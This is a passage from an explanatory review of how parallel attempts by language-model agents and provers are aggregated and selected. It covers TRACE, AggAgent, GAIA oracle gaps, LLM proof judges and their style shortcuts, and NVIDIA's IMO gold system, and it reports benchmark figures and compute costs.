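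Suppose one attempt finds a building's opening date in an archive, and another finds a passage in the same archive explaining that the building opened twice. TRACE's network can pass information from that passage to the first attempt through the shared document. It then scores each answer using the searches and evidence from the attempt that produced it, which now carry information from the other attempts. The score also depends on how many attempts gave the same answer, which is a form of voting.

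The network was trained on 16 attempts at each of 2,655 questions, with each attempt labelled right or wrong, so it is an external verifier. The table shows averages for attempts by two open models on BrowseComp-Plus, GAIA (tasks for general AI assistants) and FRAMES (questions that require finding and combining facts).

| Method with 16 attempts | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.7% |
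| Majority voting | 75.5% |
| AggAgent, with Qwen3-32B | 68.9% |
| Aggregator that reads only final answers | 76.6% |
| Aggregator that reads summaries | 77.0% |
| TRACE | 78.6% |
| Pass@16 | 90.9% |

TRACE recovered 61% of the headroom and voting 51%. AggAgent did worse than voting here, unlike in its own paper. The most likely reason is the choice of aggregator. The original experiments mostly used the same 2026 model for the attempts and the aggregation, while Zhou and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, for all aggregation. On FRAMES, a single attempt by GPT-OSS-120B was right 84.9% of the time, but AggAgent reduced this to 76.6%. With an aggregator that lowers accuracy this much, the comparison is a weak test of synthesis with a capable model.

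On shorter search questions, Zhou and colleagues tested six sets of attempts, and TRACE beat the best synthesising aggregator on three and lost on the other three. TRACE did relatively poorly when reinforcement learning had made the agents search nearly the same way each time, probably because there was little new evidence to share.

Removing the links between attempts lowered TRACE's average on the long tasks from 78.6% to 72.7%. But removing the whole part of the network that passes information around lowered it only to 75.5%, which is odd if the links account for all of the larger drop. TRACE's best result was on BrowseComp-Plus with GPT-OSS-120B, where it scored 74.3% and voting scored 66.0%, but the crude rule of choosing the attempt with the fewest tool calls scored 72.7%. That rule did worse than a single attempt in one of the GAIA tests.

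TRACE's clearest advantage is that it uses less compute. It took 0.27 GPU-hours for 3,125 of the shorter questions, compared with 3.3 for the least compute-intensive language model aggregator and about 70 for AggAgent, though AggAgent's figure includes restarts and delays.

### Actual and oracle accuracy on GAIA

Parallel agents can make separate attempts at the same task or divide one attempt into pieces. *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Xu, Tian and Jiang, 2026) combines the two. Its system ran three attempts with Qwen-Plus, an Alibaba model, and ran independent steps within each attempt at the same time. A language model then scored each attempt on whether it gave a usable answer, how strong its evidence was and whether its reasoning was consistent.

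The table compares the accuracy of the chosen answer with pass@k, which the paper calls oracle accuracy. In one version, all the attempts had the same instructions. In the other, a model first came up with a different strategy for each attempt.

| GAIA level | Original agent, one attempt | Same instructions: chosen, oracle | Different strategies: chosen, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 43.2% | 56.7%, 70.0% | 51.9%, 59.3% |
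| 2 | 25.8% | 23.1%, 42.3% | 38.7%, 48.4% |
| 3 (hardest) | 9.2% | 10.8%, 11.5% | 11.5%, 16.2% |

At level 2, attempts with the same instructions included a correct one on 42.3% of tasks, but the judge picked a correct one on only 23.1%, fewer than the original agent solved. At level 3, selection was a minor problem because at least 83% of tasks had no correct attempt.

Xu and colleagues conclude that using different strategies makes the judge's job easier at every level, but at level 3 the gap between chosen and oracle accuracy was larger with them. The figures for levels 1 and 2 are consistent with groups of only 26 to 31 results, so differences between the versions may be partly due to chance.

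The researchers sorted 104 failures into four categories: 64 errors in reasoning or calculation, 24 failures to find or check information, 11 early mistakes that spread to later steps, and 5 cases of redundant work. These were failures of the whole system, including tasks that no attempt solved, so they don't explain why the judge passed over correct attempts. They do suggest that many failures would remain even with a better judge.

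### How often is the selected proof correct?

A final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues had 13 experts grade more than 5,000 proofs written by language models. The experts had experience of mathematical olympiads or the final stages of selection for them. On problems that also had final answers, requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and that of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by almost 30%. This also matters for the earlier experiments, because most of them judged candidates by their final answers alone.

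The researchers also had o4-mini, another OpenAI model from 2025, write eight proofs for each problem and choose among them. A single proof was correct 26% of the time. When the model judged each proof alone, the one it chose was correct 36% of the time. When it used a tournament of pairwise comparisons, its choice was correct 47% of the time.

Models also judged their own proofs less accurately than other models' proofs in most cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 79.4% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 80.6% to 91.6% of those from three other models. o3 and o4-mini were also less accurate on their own proofs, but Qwen3-235B-A22B was not. This comparison is imperfect because accuracy also depends on how many of each model's proofs are correct. A selector also cannot rely on models to report their own failures. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions included a statement that the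 model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of these.

Tournaments may not always be better than judging each proof separately. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) compared a tournament of all possible pairs with the average of 32 separate judgements of each proof. Neither method was consistently better across two models and two sets of proofs. As in the earlier experiments on short answers, much of the apparent benefit of comparing candidates may disappear when each one is judged enough times on its own. However, one of the sets had only 29 problems, and only 14 of those had a correct proof to find.

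They then combined the methods to handle more proofs. GPT-OSS-120B wrote 256 proofs of a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a knockout tournament reduced these to 16, and the model judged each remaining proof another 32 times. The combined method selected a correct proof half the time, while the simpler method it was compared with never did. This was a preliminary test on one problem near the limit of the model's ability.

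### Judging proofs by their style

A judge can score well on proofs without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that marked a proof wrong if the problem contained the word "triangle", right if the text contained three dashes in a row, and wrong otherwise. This rule correctly graded 65% of the test proofs from the corpus, slightly more than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because the models often failed at geometry, while OpenAI's reasoning models tended to write correct proofs and to separate sections with dashes.

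These shortcuts would help less in choosing among eight proofs of the same problem by the same model, because the subject is the same and the formatting is probably similar. A judge's accuracy on a mixed collection is therefore a poor guide to how well it selects. Training a judge on human grades improved its verdicts on proofs but didn't reliably make it better at accepting only solutions with correct final answers. The researchers suspect it mostly learned to recognise missing justifications and other signs of poor style.

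Even a highly accurate judge can fail to pick a correct proof when correct proofs are rare. GPT-5 judged 48 proofs of two hard USAMO problems and accepted seven, though all 48 were seriously flawed. A system choosing among those seven would have picked a flawed proof every time. GPT-5 still accepted some flawed proofs when it was given a correct solution for reference, and so did a majority vote of five verdicts.

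### Four correct proofs out of six

Training and much more computation have since produced better results. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that learned both to write proofs and to find faults in them. During training, a check called meta-verification discouraged false reports of faults. With extra computation at test time, the model reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

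In 2026 NVIDIA entered a related system in the IMO, where the official graders marked its proofs. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model with 550 billion parameters. The system had no internet access, exact proof checker or other external tools. It worked as follows:

1. The three versions wrote 384 proofs of each problem.
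2. Two of them judged every proof, eight times each. The system accepted a proof only if all 16 verdicts called it complete and correct.
3. If it accepted none, the three versions revised up to 16 of the best proofs, using the judges' criticisms. This could continue for up to eight rounds.
4. All three versions scored each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7, and the system submitted the one with the highest average.

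The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. Four of its six selected proofs got full marks, and the other two got one point each. Its own judges and a separate panel of models had both estimated a total of about 32, and the whole difference came from the two failed problems. Moshkov and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a blind spot that the model judges share. But if the judges gave the four successful proofs full marks, they gave the other two only about 4 of 14 points combined, so they evidently recognised that those proofs had serious problems.

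The judges could also recognise progress on a problem that the system had not solved. The search continued after the contest and produced a new attempt at one such problem. The judges rated it above the submitted proof but did not accept it as complete. Independent mathematicians, without the official marking scheme, gave it four points out of seven. These are good results for models judging proofs written by versions of the same model, but they took a lot of compute, with 2.3 billion tokens used in the contest run. Six problems are also too few to estimate how often such a system selects a correct proof.

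### What developers have disclosed

NVIDIA's disclosure is unusually complete. It includes the trained models, data, code and submitted proofs, so outsiders can see how the system generates and selects its answers. But NVIDIA built the system for a competition, and outsiders can't infer from it how other companies' products work.

*TCS-BENCH* (2026), by Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues at Google, describes an internal system called Colosseum in less detail. The benchmark asks models to prove 300 results from theoretical computer science papers, and a Gemini model grades the proofs against the published ones. A version of Colosseum that combines Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 71%, compared with 30.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. These scores don't show how much of the gain comes from choosing among parallel attempts.

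Paparas and colleagues report scores of 52% for Gemini 3.1 DeepThink and 68% for GPT-5.6 Pro. Either product might use parallel attempts, but higher scores could also come from longer reasoning or a stronger model, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether aggregation helped.

The AggAgent paper calls parallel attempts natural for deployed systems and cites Anthropic, the coding tool Cursor and the developers of the Kimi models. But a product that runs several agents at once may not be selecting among competing answers. The agents may be working on different parts of one task, a distinction Xu and colleagues draw. We would know whether a product relies on a model's judgement of its own attempts only if its developer said whether the agents attempt the same task and what chooses the final answer.
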